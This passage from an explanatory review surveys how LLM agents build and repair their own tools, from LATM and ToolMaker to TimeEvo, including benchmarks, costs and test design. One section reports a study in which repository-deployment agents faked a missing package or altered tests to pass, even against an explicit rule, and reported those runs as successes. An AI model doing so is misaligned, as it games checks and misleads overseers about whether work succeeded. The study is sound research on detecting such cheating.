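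A function can do the wrong thing without producing an error message, so Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, tested functions by having an agent use them. In their method, LearnAct, GPT-4 writes a few functions that combine basic actions, and the agent tries them on three training tasks. GPT-4 then examines a failed action and either rewrites the function or adds a note on how to use it. GPT-4 produces four revisions, and the software keeps the one with the highest score for completed tasks and valid actions.

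On ALFWorld's household chores, GPT-4 succeeded 48.6% of the time with the basic actions and 72.2% with LearnAct's functions. A simplified version of Voyager's method, which checked new functions but didn't keep revising them, reached 58.0%. LearnAct's score fell to 62.0% when it could add notes but not rewrite functions, and only to 71.5% when it could rewrite functions but not add notes. This is a good reason to think that rewriting functions is the more useful kind of repair, and LATM's maker leaves it out because it is allowed to correct only the calls.

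Repeated repair can make a tool worse. LearnAct did best after two rounds of learning, and further rounds tended to hurt its performance because the functions became too specific to the three training tasks. A tool maker that can rewrite its function needs extra held-out examples to catch this overfitting.

LearnAct also shows a limit to what a cheaper model can gain from a stronger model's tools. With functions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5's score on ALFWorld's household chores rose only from 24.8% to 35.8%. One tool call solved the whole problem in LATM's tests, but in ALFWorld the model still has to decide where to look and what to do next, however good its functions are.

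### Should the maker also be a user?

In LATM, GPT-4 writes tools for GPT-3.5 but gets no feedback on whether GPT-3.5 can use them. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticises this separation and trains one model for both jobs. In half of the training tasks, the model writes a tool from four examples. In the other half, it uses a stored tool but sees only the tool's name, description and parameters, not its code. New tools face a much tougher check than LATM's three tests. A tool earns reward for each of 16 hidden, harder questions that a recent copy of the model answers by calling it.

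They trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on ten kinds of reasoning problem that were not in its training, where it averaged 79.9%. Without this training, the same model scored 58.3% with LATM and 76.5% with CRAFT. A 30-billion-parameter model using LATM scored 74.1%. The small lead over CRAFT deserves some caution, because Tam and colleagues also found that fixing grading bugs raised the scores of two other tool-making methods by 15 and 16 points. The trained model's tools also helped a 350-million-parameter model and the 30-billion-parameter one, so practising with its own tools doesn't seem to have made it write tools that only it could use.

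### Small functions, written from scratch

Most of the tools in these experiments were very simple. LATM's tool for sorting words just calls Python's built-in sorting function. LearnAct ended with an average of fewer than four functions per task. CREATOR limited each response to 512 tokens, which is enough for a short function but not a large program. Qian and colleagues said the correctness of larger projects remained questionable.

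The tools also had little access to an operating system. LATM's maker could use only the standard library, Voyager's skills controlled a game character, and CRAFT's image functions called vision models that people had already set up. These systems wrote their tools from scratch and were not designed to install other people's software or diagnose failed installations.

That is enough for sorting words or scheduling meetings, but the biologist would soon want more. A tool maker might write sixty lines of code that count well-separated cells. The best cell-finding programs, however, depend on large codebases and models trained on thousands of images. To use one of these programs, an agent has to build its tool from an existing repository.

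## How does ToolMaker turn a research repository into a tool?

The biologist might read a paper on cell counting and find its program and trained model in a public GitHub repository. Before her agent can call the program, somebody has to download it, install the packages it depends on, find the part that counts cells and write a short function around it. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ToolMaker that does this work. ToolMaker is separate from LATM, whose code Cai and colleagues published under the name LLM-ToolMaker.

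ToolMaker starts from a tool definition, which contains a one-sentence description of the task, the repository's address and a list of arguments with an example value for each. Apart from the address, the biologist's definition might look like this:

```
def count_cells(image="image_01.tif", outlines="outlines_01.png"):
    """Count the cells in a microscope image and save their outlines."""
```

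The example values form one complete call, but the definition doesn't include the correct count. ToolMaker must produce a working environment and a Python function that does the task inside it from this definition. The environment is a Docker image, a saved copy of a small isolated system with its own files and packages, so the tool can run on other machines. The isolation also helps with security, because a stranger's repository may contain malicious code.

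### The algorithm

At any moment, the state of the work is a pair s = (h, e), where h is the conversation history and e is the environment. A call to the language model adds a message to h, and a command, such as one that installs a package, can change e. Some steps need a single model call, and others use an agent. ToolMaker works in this order:

1. Install: an agent starts in a clean environment that contains Python and little else. It reads the repository's documentation and downloads the packages, models and data it considers necessary.
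2. Save: the software stores a snapshot of the result, ē. It also records every command that changed the environment, so a script can rebuild it.
3. Explore: an agent with a fresh history reads the repository and gathers what it needs to write the tool.
4. Plan: the model writes a step-by-step plan.
5. Implement: the model writes the Python function.
6. Run: the software restores ē and runs the function on the example call.
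7. Assess: the model reads the result and any error messages. If it judges the run successful, ToolMaker returns ē and the function, and the work is done.
8. Diagnose: if not, an agent looks for the cause, including in any files the run left behind, and plans a fix.
9. Rewrite: the model writes a new version of the function.
10. Summarise: the model describes the failed attempt in a short note, and ToolMaker goes back to step 6.

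The software restores the environment before each run because earlier steps may have changed it. Suppose the third version of `count_cells` saves `outlines_01.png` but crashes before it returns a count. If that file stayed, a fourth version that saved nothing could still appear to have produced the outlines. Or the diagnosing agent might install a missing package by hand, and the next version would then work only on that machine. Starting from ē each time shows whether the function works in the environment that ToolMaker will deliver.

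The snapshot never changes after step 2, so if the installing agent left out a package, the function has to install that package itself or run without it.

ToolMaker also resets the history. If h̄ is the history just after the plan, σ the collected notes on failed attempts and m the current code, then each new attempt begins with

h = h̄ ⊕ σ ⊕ m,

where ⊕ means "followed by". The model can therefore see what it has already tried without rereading every old error message.

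Unlike LATM's maker, ToolMaker can rewrite the whole function after a failed run. But LATM's tests contained known answers, while ToolMaker's model has only the task description, the output and the error messages in step 7. It can therefore check whether the result is plausible, but not whether it is correct. It would probably reject a count of −3 or an empty file, but a count of 198 would look plausible even if the biologist's image holds 214 cells.

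### TM-Bench

Wölflein and colleagues built TM-Bench, a benchmark of 15 tasks, to measure how often the finished tools were correct. Six tasks come from pathology (the study of diseased tissue), two from radiology, two from work on genes and proteins, and five from other fields. Some tasks need a single call to a function in the repository, while others need several steps, large data files and a graphics processor.

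Each task has two or three test calls, 42 in total, with inputs that ToolMaker doesn't have access to while it writes the tool. A set of 124 unit tests checks the results. Depending on the task, they check whether the function ran without crashing, the output has the right type and dimensions, the expected files exist, and the values are correct. A tool counts as correct only if it passes every unit test on every test call.

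These held-out tests are an improvement on earlier work. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a newer benchmark for tool creation, lists TM-Bench as having held-out unit tests, unlike the benchmarks used for LATM, CREATOR and CRAFT. But it also lists TM-Bench as lacking negative tests, which check that a tool rejects bad input.

For several tasks, however, the tests are weak. One tool turns a retinal image into a vector. Its tests check the vector's shape and type and whether the function ran, so a list of random numbers of the right length would pass. For a tool that answers medical questions, the tests check that the function ran and that the answer is text.

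### Twelve correct tools against three

Wölflein and colleagues compared ToolMaker with OpenHands, a general agent for software engineering. They asked it for the same two products and reused much of ToolMaker's prompts, with extra instructions to test its work. ToolMaker made 12 of the 15 tools correctly and OpenHands made three. These are the results for eight of the tasks:

| The tool's job | Tests passed, ToolMaker | ToolMaker's corrections | ToolMaker's cost | Tests passed, OpenHands |
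|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make predictions from a table of patient data | 9 of 9 | 1 | $0.23 | 9 of 9 |
| Turn a tissue image into numerical features | 9 of 9 | 1 | $0.35 | 9 of 9 |
| Answer a medical question | 6 of 6 | 3 | $0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| Turn a retinal image into a vector | 6 of 6 | 5 | $0.97 | 0 of 6 |
| Train a classifier on tissue slides | 9 of 9 | 9 | $2.27 | 0 of 9 |
| Predict which parts of a protein lie close together | 13 of 15 | 1 | $0.66 | Installation failed |
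| Compute a p-value for a tissue biomarker | 4 of 6 | 1 | $0.61 | 4 of 6 |
| Train a model to outline organs in scans | 0 of 4 | 9 | $2.90 | 0 of 4 |

ToolMaker got nine tasks right that OpenHands got wrong, and OpenHands got none right that ToolMaker got wrong. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 256 comparisons. ToolMaker's 80% success rate is much less certain. Even if the 15 tasks were a random sample of research repositories, which they aren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

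OpenHands often failed before it had a tool to test. For seven tasks, its installation script crashed in a clean environment. ToolMaker avoids some of these failures because it must run its function from the restored snapshot before finishing. According to the paper, ToolMaker corrected each of its 15 tools at least once, and about four times on average. Nobody tested ToolMaker without the correction loop, but judging by these figures, it would have finished very few tools.

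Both systems ran mainly on GPT-4o, but ToolMaker also used o1-mini, a reasoning model, to write the plan and the first version of the function.

### What a correct tool costs

An attempt cost $0.94 on average with ToolMaker and $0.15 with OpenHands. Dividing the cost of all 15 attempts by the number of correct tools gives

ToolMaker: 15 × $0.94 / 12 ≈ $1.18

OpenHands: 15 × $0.15 / 3 = $0.75.

OpenHands's apparent cost advantage over ToolMaker comes from averages that cover different sets of tools. OpenHands made only three correct tools, all of them easy ones and all among the four that cost ToolMaker the least. On the nine harder tasks that only ToolMaker solved, OpenHands spent money without producing a tool that passed, so its cost per correct tool there has no finite value.

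On these tasks, an operator would not save money by trying OpenHands first and using ToolMaker only after a failure. The 15 OpenHands attempts would cost about $2.25 and would save only the $1.11 it cost to build the three easy tools with ToolMaker. The operator would also need tests with known answers to identify which OpenHands tools had failed.

All these sums are small compared with an afternoon's wages for someone installing research software. A wrong count that the biologist doesn't notice would cost her far more than a dollar.

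### Nine corrections, and one missing example

The tissue classifier shows what the loop can do. The task supplies whole-slide images, which are very large scans of tissue, and a table of clinical data. The tool must use a published program called STAMP to train a model that predicts a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease or its type, from the images. STAMP has to turn each slide into numerical features before it can train the model.

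The one-sentence task description asked for a trained model, and ToolMaker had to discover the feature step itself. After nine corrections, 33 actions and about 1.25 million tokens, the function did both steps and passed all nine tests. The tests check that the function ran and that a trained model exists with the expected number of parameters. Passing them shows that ToolMaker assembled the pipeline, but a pathologist would still have to evaluate the classifier because the tests don't check how well it predicts.

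More corrections don't always lead to a working tool. The tool for outlining organs also went through nine corrections, cost more than any other and failed every test.

The protein tool failed in a different way. It is meant to predict a contact map, which shows which parts of a protein lie close together, from the protein's amino acid sequence. It passed two of its three test calls. Unlike the example call, the third used a sequence containing a mask token, a placeholder for an unknown amino acid. The function ran without an error and returned output of the right type, but the values were wrong.

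When Wölflein and colleagues put a mask token in the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. They conclude that the example needs to be representative of the task. That is good advice, but the second run wasn't a fair test, because they already knew which kind of input had caused the failure. The biologist won't know this in advance. If she gives ToolMaker an image of well-separated cells, it may write a tool that fails on touching ones. One example can't cover everything, so she should also count the cells in a few varied images by hand and compare her counts with the tool's.

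The biomarker tool is the clearest sign that ToolMaker's own assessment can accept a wrong result. Its function ran and returned the right types of output on both test calls, but both p-values (measures of how easily chance alone could produce a result) were wrong. Such an error is hard for a model to spot when the p-value is between 0 and 1, as it should be. OpenHands failed the same two tests, so the task description may not have explained the calculation clearly.

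### Paper summaries and other models

Wölflein and colleagues also tried giving both systems a summary of the paper behind each repository, written by GPT-4o with the task in mind. In other runs they changed the model:

| System | Correct tools, of 15 | Test calls passed, of 42 | Average cost | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker | 12 | 37 | $0.94 | 21.8 |
| ToolMaker with paper summaries | 11 | 34 | $0.71 | 18.1 |
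| ToolMaker with o3-mini | 9 | 28 | $0.55 | 14.1 |
| OpenHands | 3 | 9 | $0.15 | 7.5 |
| OpenHands with paper summaries | 3 | 9 | $0.12 | 6.6 |
| OpenHands with o3-mini | 1 | 2 | $0.04 | 1.9 |
| OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 6 | $0.13 | 5.2 |

The summaries made ToolMaker cheaper but not more accurate. With a summary, the tissue classifier needed five corrections instead of nine and cost $0.76 instead of $2.27. Overall, ToolMaker made one fewer correct tool with summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenHands made three correct tools both with and without summaries, but they weren't the same three, so success on a particular repository probably depends partly on luck.

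With o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, ToolMaker's cost per correct tool fell to about $0.92. ToolMaker made three fewer tools, but still made three times as many correct ones as OpenHands did with GPT-4o. So its lead doesn't seem to come mainly from o1-mini's help.

In the o3-mini run, ToolMaker spent a third of the money on one task, the organ-outlining tool. It made 30 corrections at a cost of $2.74, and the tool still failed every test. The printed algorithm doesn't limit the number of corrections and stops only when the model judges a result successful. An operator should set a limit and treat reaching it as a failure.

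### Repositories that were known to work

Wölflein and colleagues included a repository in TM-Bench only after they had installed and used it successfully. This was sensible for a benchmark, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a failure came from the agent or the repository. But it means the 80% applies only to repositories that a person could get running. Research code is often out of date, badly documented or incomplete. As they point out, nothing guarantees that a given repository will work.

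The researchers also acknowledge that passing a few tests doesn't prove a tool correct, and that clinical research would need much stricter checks by experts. The version of GPT-4o they used dates from August 2024.

The ToolMaker paper warns that people could misuse automatic tool making in the life sciences to create harmful agents or bioweapons, and that a fully automated research system might produce dangerous compounds or protocols by accident. It calls for safety measures and guidelines but proposes no specific ones.

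The code in these repositories is already public, so ToolMaker doesn't reveal any new method. It does let people use the code without knowing how to install and run it. This helps honest biologists, and it may also help someone with worse intentions who lacks the same skill. TM-Bench contains no harmful tasks, so its results don't show whether the model would refuse to build a dangerous tool.

### Finding the repository as well

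ToolMaker needs the repository's address, while an earlier system, OpenAgent, can also search for a repository itself. *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAgent, which is designed to answer a user's question in three phases: find a suitable repository, set it up and apply it. Each phase has an agent in charge, which can hand smaller jobs to other agents. One of these other agents reads the repository's issues and pull requests, where users report problems and propose changes to the code.

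The OpenAct benchmark has 339 queries in seven domains, including finance, chemistry and computer vision. They come from 113 questions about 21 repositories. Each question is asked once with the repository's address, once with a hint about the field and once with neither, so the benchmark is less varied than the number of queries suggests. OpenAgent found the right repository for 96% of the queries with an address, 66% of those with a hint and 32% of those with neither. An agent that has to find its own software therefore often fails before it installs anything.

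With GPT-4, OpenAgent answered an average of 47.3% of the queries correctly across the domains. ReAct, a simpler agent with the same actions, answered 24.6%. Another copy of GPT-4 graded the answers by comparing them with those of experts. Without the issues and pull requests, OpenAgent's score fell to 40.3%. These pages can contain fixes that the official instructions lack, but the agent doesn't always use them. In one case, the repository's installation file was out of date and a pull request contained a working one, but OpenAgent sometimes tried to patch the old file instead.

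Using a repository can also make performance worse. On chemistry questions, GPT-4 without tools scored 68.2% and OpenAgent scored 34.9%. Lyu and colleagues explain that forcing an agent to use tools can cause errors on questions the model could already answer.

OpenAgent can store a working environment with notes on how to use it. On 51 queries about two difficult repositories, this raised its score from 47.0% to 82.3%. However, the notes came from earlier attempts at the same 51 queries, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help with new ones. ToolMaker produces a function, which is easier to reuse because another agent can call it with new arguments without reading any notes.

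The two systems' scores aren't comparable. OpenAct grades answers to questions, and two thirds of its queries don't name the repository, whereas TM-Bench tests finished functions built from repositories that the user has already chosen.

### Repositories as tools in 2026

Later systems mostly package their tools for MCP, so that different agents can call them. *Code2MCP* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) converts a repository into an MCP service. *Paper2Agent* (2025) starts from a paper and its code, and adds an agent that can answer questions using the paper's methods.

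The largest test comes from Di, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRosella*, who tried to convert 122 scientific repositories. A conversion counted as successful if it produced at least three tools that an agent could call correctly and that returned valid output. These are the success rates:

| Method | Repositories converted, of 122 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in a single pass | 10 (8.2%) |
| ToolRosella before repairs | 41 (33.6%) |
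| ToolRosella after three rounds of repair | 75 (61.5%) |
| Engineers assisted by GPT-5.3-Codex | 110 (90.2%) |

The result for GPT-5.3-Codex is weak evidence of how good the model is as an agent, because the model had to write everything at once and couldn't run the code and fix it. The engineers used the same model and converted 90% of the repositories, so most of the set was convertible. ToolRosella converted about two thirds as many. It took about seven minutes per repository, compared with 32 for the engineers, but those times leave out the work still needed on the 47 repositories it couldn't convert.

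Installation remains the main difficulty. Of the 81 repositories that failed before repairs, 61 had problems with packages or the environment, such as a missing module. Repairs fixed 34 of the 81, more than half of them in the first round.

Di and colleagues also report that an agent with the resulting tools completed 84.0% of a set of scientific tasks. Engineers had supplied the tools for the repositories that ToolRosella couldn't convert, so that figure doesn't measure automatic conversion alone.

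ToolRosella covers far more repositories than ToolMaker did, and its results give a better idea of what to expect from research code in general. It still relies on the same cycle of running, diagnosing and rewriting. None of these results comes from TM-Bench, so they don't show how a current model would do on that benchmark's 15 tasks.

Newer agents have become good at installation itself. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, reports that SetupX, which uses separate agents to check its work, passed on 92 of 100 Python repositories, compared with 73 for Claude Code. But such figures depend heavily on the check used. The SetupX researchers found that 90% of repositories passed when they only scanned the code for missing packages, but 38% passed when they loaded the packages. *EnvAgent* (2026) similarly argues that a successful build and launch doesn't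 show that the software has the functions its users need, so its benchmark applies 2,108 checks to 54 repositories.

Matter's experiments show how a self-made check can go wrong even with recent models. The test repositories needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a private server. Their tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or altered the tests. When SetupX used Qwen3.5 Plus with no rule against either, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs. With an explicit rule in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. SetupX reported most of these runs as successes.

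The same thing could happen to the biologist if her cell-counting program needs a package that only the microscope's manufacturer supplies. An agent could write a fake version that returns believable outlines, and these might well pass ToolMaker's assessment. In a small agent that Matter built for the purpose, the cheating stopped when the prompt contained a direct rule and the agent had a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked a package in any of the 16 runs under those conditions. ToolMaker's algorithm has no such way to stop, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

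## Do tools made by agents work, and when do they pay?

ToolMaker built one tool at a time, and people tested the results. An agent that keeps adding to its own library also needs its tools to work on later tasks and to save more resources than they use. Papers on several systems from 2026 report gains from such libraries, but a study that tested the tools directly found that almost all the tools failed.

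### Writing tools while solving problems

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, describe Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE), in which an agent builds its library while it answers science questions. For each question, the agent works as follows:

1. It splits the question into small computations.
2. For each computation, it searches the library for a function with a similar enough description.
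3. If it finds none, it writes a function and checks that the code runs and suits the field.
4. It splits the new function into smaller ones and stores those that don't closely resemble a function already in the library.
5. It uses the functions to work out the answer.

The stated aim is to solve as many questions as possible with a small library. If Pₜ is question t and Lₜ is the library at that point, the agent should maximise

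Σ [solved(Pₜ, Lₜ) − λ|Lₜ|],

where the sum runs over all the questions, solved is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, |Lₜ| is the number of tools and λ is a charge per tool. The charge applies again at every question. With λ = 0.001, a tool that stays in the library for 2,000 questions has to produce at least two extra correct answers to justify its place.

Finding the best library under this formula would take too much computation, so TTE uses a simple pruning rule instead. If u(A) is the number of times the agent has used tool A, then

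Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ \ {A : u(A) < θ and |Lₜ| > C}.

Once the library holds more than C tools (500 in the experiments), the software deletes those with fewer than θ uses. The rule doesn't measure correctness, so it would keep a popular `count_cells` tool that counts touching cells as one, and might delete a correct tool for a rare dye.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, TTE answered 45% of the questions in SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, compared with 37% for the best other method. On SciEvo it scored 62%, compared with 56%. SciBench is the safer comparison, because Lu and colleagues made SciEvo themselves and used TTE to build its 925 tools.

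It is uncertain how much TTE's tools improve on using no tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo without tools scores 33% on SciEvo in the main comparison but 50% to 55% in a breakdown by subject, where TTE's tools add only 4 to 12 points. The published prompt also includes an instruction for the model to "simulate" running its functions, so it is unclear how often Python did the arithmetic.

Larger tool libraries sometimes made the results worse. On materials science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.1% with no tools, 43.3% with a library of 100 and 33.4% with a library of 500. Lu and colleagues think near-duplicates crowded out the right tool in the search.

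TTE writes a tool when its search finds nothing suitable. CAR (Create And Replan; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can write one while planning or after a step has failed. The agent retries a failed step up to three times. If it still fails, a model diagnoses the problem and the planner rewrites the rest of the plan, keeping the completed steps. In one example, the agent needed the 100th Fibonacci number and wrote a function that called itself so many times that Python stopped it. The new plan was to write a version with a loop. That worked, and the agent reused it for the next question.

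To test CAR, Wang and colleagues took 995 questions that come with suitable tools and removed the tools that an agent could write itself, such as calculators, but kept those that need outside data. Qwen3-Plus answered 53.9% of the questions with CAR and 45.0% with the next best method.

Less than half of that lead came from making tools, since CAR still scored 50.1% when it couldn't make any. With all the original tools available, it scored 54.6% when it could make new ones and 50.5% when it couldn't. Tool making therefore added about four points whether or not any original tools were missing, so it seems to have done more than replace missing tools. Compared with the best other method, CAR used a third more input tokens and produced three times as many output tokens.

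### Tools tested before deployment

The best evidence that self-made tools can work comes from an Amazon warehouse. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent there that diagnoses problems at the dock where packages leave the building, such as a robot standing idle. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 checks, each answered true, false or no data. Originally, a helper agent wrote and ran new code for every check needed each time an alarm came in, even though the procedure and the databases stayed the same. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues replaced this code with self-made tools.

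The new system turns each check into a tool before deployment. The helper agent first works through three past cases, and the software records its queries, the data returned and whether its answers were right. A stronger model uses this record and the written procedure to write a function. The software tests the function on 100 to 200 cases with known answers. If the function gets any wrong, the model diagnoses the failures and rewrites it, up to three times.

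Kujanpää and colleagues then tested the functions on 8,022 held-out cases. A tool passed only if it got every case for its check right:

| What the tool-making model had | Tools that passed |
|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7% |
| Procedure and recorded queries | 84.9% |
| Procedure, tests and repairs | 89.3% |
| All of these | 94.5% |

In the library that Amazon deployed, 42 of the 44 tools passed. Tools that failed in these experiments typically got only one to three of about 200 cases wrong.

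In production, the median time per alarm fell by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the agent's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Each drop amounts to about 15 fewer mistakes, a relative reduction of 36% for the first model and 53% for the second. The helper agent had sometimes used a similar but wrong measurement, or reached the right conclusion and reported it incorrectly. A fixed function that returns a short verdict prevents both errors.

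Because the verdicts were short, the main agent could call the tools itself and no longer needed the helper agent. Removing the helper cut the median time by a further 62% in an offline test that used the same model in both arrangements.

### 215 tools that scored zero

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found almost the opposite in *Beyond Task Completion: A Verification-vs.-Conformance Gap in Tool-Evolving Agents*. They tested the tools separately because a correct answer to a task doesn't show that the tool behind it is correct.

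They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, through eight sessions of 11 tasks each, three times over. The tasks included decoding unfamiliar file formats and fitting curves. Some called for a new tool, and later ones gave the agent a chance to reuse it, combine it with others or apply it to awkward inputs. The agent made tools in one of three ways:

- With the one-shot method, it wrote a function and added it to the library without checking it.
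- With the ToolMaker-style method, it diagnosed problems and rewrote the function, but it had no research repository to work from.
- With the CREATOR-style method, it decided whether it needed a tool before writing one.

The researchers kept every tool and ran it on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen. A correctness score of zero means that the tool gave no right answers at all:

| Method | Tools | Tools that scored zero |
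|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 119 | 119 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 19 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 77 |
| Total | 222 | 215 (96.8%) |

In each of the three runs, the CREATOR-style method produced one tool that got everything right, and each time that tool checked records against a set of rules.

It's unclear whether these tests were fair to tools written for a single task. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote the tests before any of the tools existed, and functions written by people pass all 16 sets. Someone who knows exactly what a tool should do can therefore pass them, but the agent may not have had enough information to work that out from its task.

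Some tools may also have been tested on a job they weren't written to do. Each tool had to pass the tests for the whole capability its task required, even if it was only a helper function. In a separate set of runs with Claude Sonnet, a function that computes a standard checksum and one that computes a standard authentication code both scored zero for correctness. Either may contain a bug, but even a correct checksum function would fail a test that requires decoding a whole file. With the one-shot method, Haiku made about five tools per session, although only two tasks in each session were meant to require a new capability, so many of the 119 tools could have been helpers or duplicates.

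So 96.8% probably overstates the share of functions that failed at their intended task. The library is still hard to reuse, because a later agent that needs a file decoder will find almost nothing that works.

The tools didn't clearly help with the original tasks either. In the main runs, the agent passed 35.8% of the graded tasks with one-shot tools and 33.7% when it couldn't make tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It passed about 29% with each of the other two methods.

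Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the failures silent because the tools run cleanly and return wrong values. But the tools crashed on about half of the deliberately awkward inputs, and about two thirds of the graded tasks failed, so there were plenty of warning signs. One Sonnet run is more worrying because the session had a 95% success rate even though the decoder it relied on got every held-out input wrong.

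This pilot used one small model, and the three runs of each session mostly gave the same results, so the 222 tools are closer to eight independent tests than to 222. The pilot adapted the methods it took from ToolMaker and CREATOR, so their scores aren't evidence against the original systems.

Testing and repair explain only part of why the Amazon tools did so much better, since three quarters of them passed when the model had only the written procedure. That procedure gave each tool one narrow question to answer and a fixed format for its inputs and outputs, while Haiku had to infer a general tool from one task. Amazon also used stronger models to make its tools. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but a clear specification probably matters as much as the number of tests.

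### Instructions that models write for themselves

An agent can also store written advice, often called a skill, instead of a function. *SkillsBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests how well skills work across different tasks. According to *Beyond Task Completion*, the benchmark showed that skills help with some tasks and hurt with others, especially when models write the skills themselves.

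The Haiku pilot also tested a method that stores advice instead of functions. The agent passed 33.2% of the graded tasks with the advice and 33.7% without it. Bad advice may be harder to find than a bad function, because nobody can run advice on an input with a known answer. The operator has to compare the agent's results with and without the advice.

### One wrong tool, twenty wrong answers

Suppose an agent answers twenty questions separately, with a 5% chance of error on each. It makes one error on average and gets all twenty right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it instead writes one tool that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and uses it for all twenty, it still makes one error on average, but it gets everything right 95% of the time and everything wrong 5% of the time. The standard deviation of the number of errors rises from about 1 to 4.4.

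If the biologist needs every count in a batch to be correct, the tool is a much better choice. But its errors are more dangerous when they occur, because a shared error doesn't cancel out in an average the way separate errors partly do. For example, a `count_cells` that merges touching cells undercounts crowded images most. If she is testing a drug that slows cell growth, the untreated images will be the crowded ones, so the drug will look less effective than it is.

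Repeating the work doesn't expose this kind of error, because a fixed function returns the same wrong count every time. If she instead asks a model to count the same image three times and gets different answers, she knows something is wrong. Errors also spread when one tool calls another, as Voyager's skills did.

One hand count is enough to catch a tool that is always wrong, but most faulty tools are wrong only on certain inputs. Checking twenty images by hand has an 88% chance of catching a failure if `count_cells` fails on one image in ten, but only about a 10% chance if it fails on one in 200, like the better of the faulty Amazon tools. Once she finds the fault, though, one repair corrects all later counts, and she can rerun the old images.

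### Tests before a tool joins the library

LATM's three tests and TTE's basic checks would not reliably stop a tool that returns believable but wrong numbers. *TimeEvo* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a much stricter test. The paper describes an agent that answers questions about time series, which are measurements recorded over time, such as heart rate or traffic.

An average score can stay almost the same even when many answers get worse. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna revise its answers to ten sets of questions once. Of the 147 answers it changed, 49 went from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong and 42 from one wrong answer to another, but its average score moved by less than a point. TimeEvo therefore compares the agent with and without its new tools on each question.

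The agent first groups the questions it got wrong by the measurement it was missing. For each group, it then writes a function that may return numbers but never an answer. In one case, the agent had judged a series by its overall spread, and the new tool instead compared two neighbouring stretches of the series. Each tool has to correct at least one held-out error from its group without making many correct answers wrong.

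The tools that survive then face a test together, because tools that help individually can interfere with one another. The agent answers a full set of validation questions with and without them. Let h be the number of questions that the new tools fix, m the number they break and n the number compared. The net gain and its lower bound are

δ = (h − m) / n

δ_lb = δ − 1.96 × √max(h + m, 1) / n.

The strict rule admits the tools if h and δ_lb are both above zero. If at least one answer has changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, this is equivalent to h − m > 1.96√(h + m). The net gain therefore has to be larger when the tools change more answers in either direction.

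A looser rule also applies when the agent has only one round of tool making. It admits the tools if they fix at least three more questions than they break, if this net gain is at least 2% of the questions, and if they break no more than 10%. These are the results for some invented cases with 100 questions:

| Fixed | Broken | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | Admit | Admit |
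| 10 | 6 | Reject | Admit |
| 3 | 0 | Reject | Admit |
| 9 | 7 | Reject | Reject |

The strict rule protects against luck much better than the looser one. Suppose a set of tools has no real effect, and 16 answers change between right and wrong by chance. The tools would pass the strict rule about 4% of the time and the looser rule about 23% of the time. The main experiments used a single round, so passing the looser rule was enough for admission.

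If the tools fail, the software removes any that clearly did harm and tests the rest once more. It doesn't run a third test, because repeated testing would eventually select tools that happen to suit the validation questions.

On separate test questions, average scores rose by 8.8 points for GPT-5.6-luna, 7.2 for GPT-5.6-terra and 8.7 for GPT-5.4-mini. With 21 tools written by experts, they rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, and scores for spotting anomalies fell by 6 to 9 points. Tools written by people therefore need this kind of test too. The library that GPT-5.6-luna made also raised the average score of Claude Opus 5, a model from another company, from 55.6% to 66.1%.

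On the anomaly questions, GPT-5.4-mini gained 16.25 points with the admission test. In a run that accepted the tools without the test, the model scored 1.25 points lower than it did with no tools. The test wrongly admitted one library that lowered the final score by 1.27 points and wrongly rejected one that would have raised it by 5. Every library that met the strict rule improved the final score.

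TimeEvo tests whether a tool helps an agent answer questions, not whether the tool's output is correct. A `count_cells` tool that reports 10% too few cells on every image could pass because it still helps an agent decide which of two samples has more, but it would give the wrong answer when someone asked for the actual number. A tool that people will reuse for new purposes therefore also needs held-out tests of its own output, like those in the Amazon study. Amazon's engineers test new versions of the whole agent further by running them alongside the old one on live alarms while people review any differences.

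### When to make a tool

Making a tool is worthwhile when the same job comes up often, someone can check the output, and the inputs stay much the same. The Amazon system meets all three conditions. Its whole library took about 800,000 tokens to generate, and the tools cut the agent's output by about 8,800 tokens per alarm. By the formula used earlier for LATM, the library breaks even after about 91 alarms. The stronger model that made the tools probably costs more per token, but even at ten times the price, the library would break even after about 910 alarms, and the tools have already handled more than 5,000. These estimates leave out the work of preparing test cases and reviewing the tools.

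The model doesn't need many test cases while it is writing a tool. In the Amazon experiments, about 92% of tools passed the held-out tests when the model had five labelled cases per check, and almost as many passed when it had none. But finding the faulty tools still required the held-out cases.

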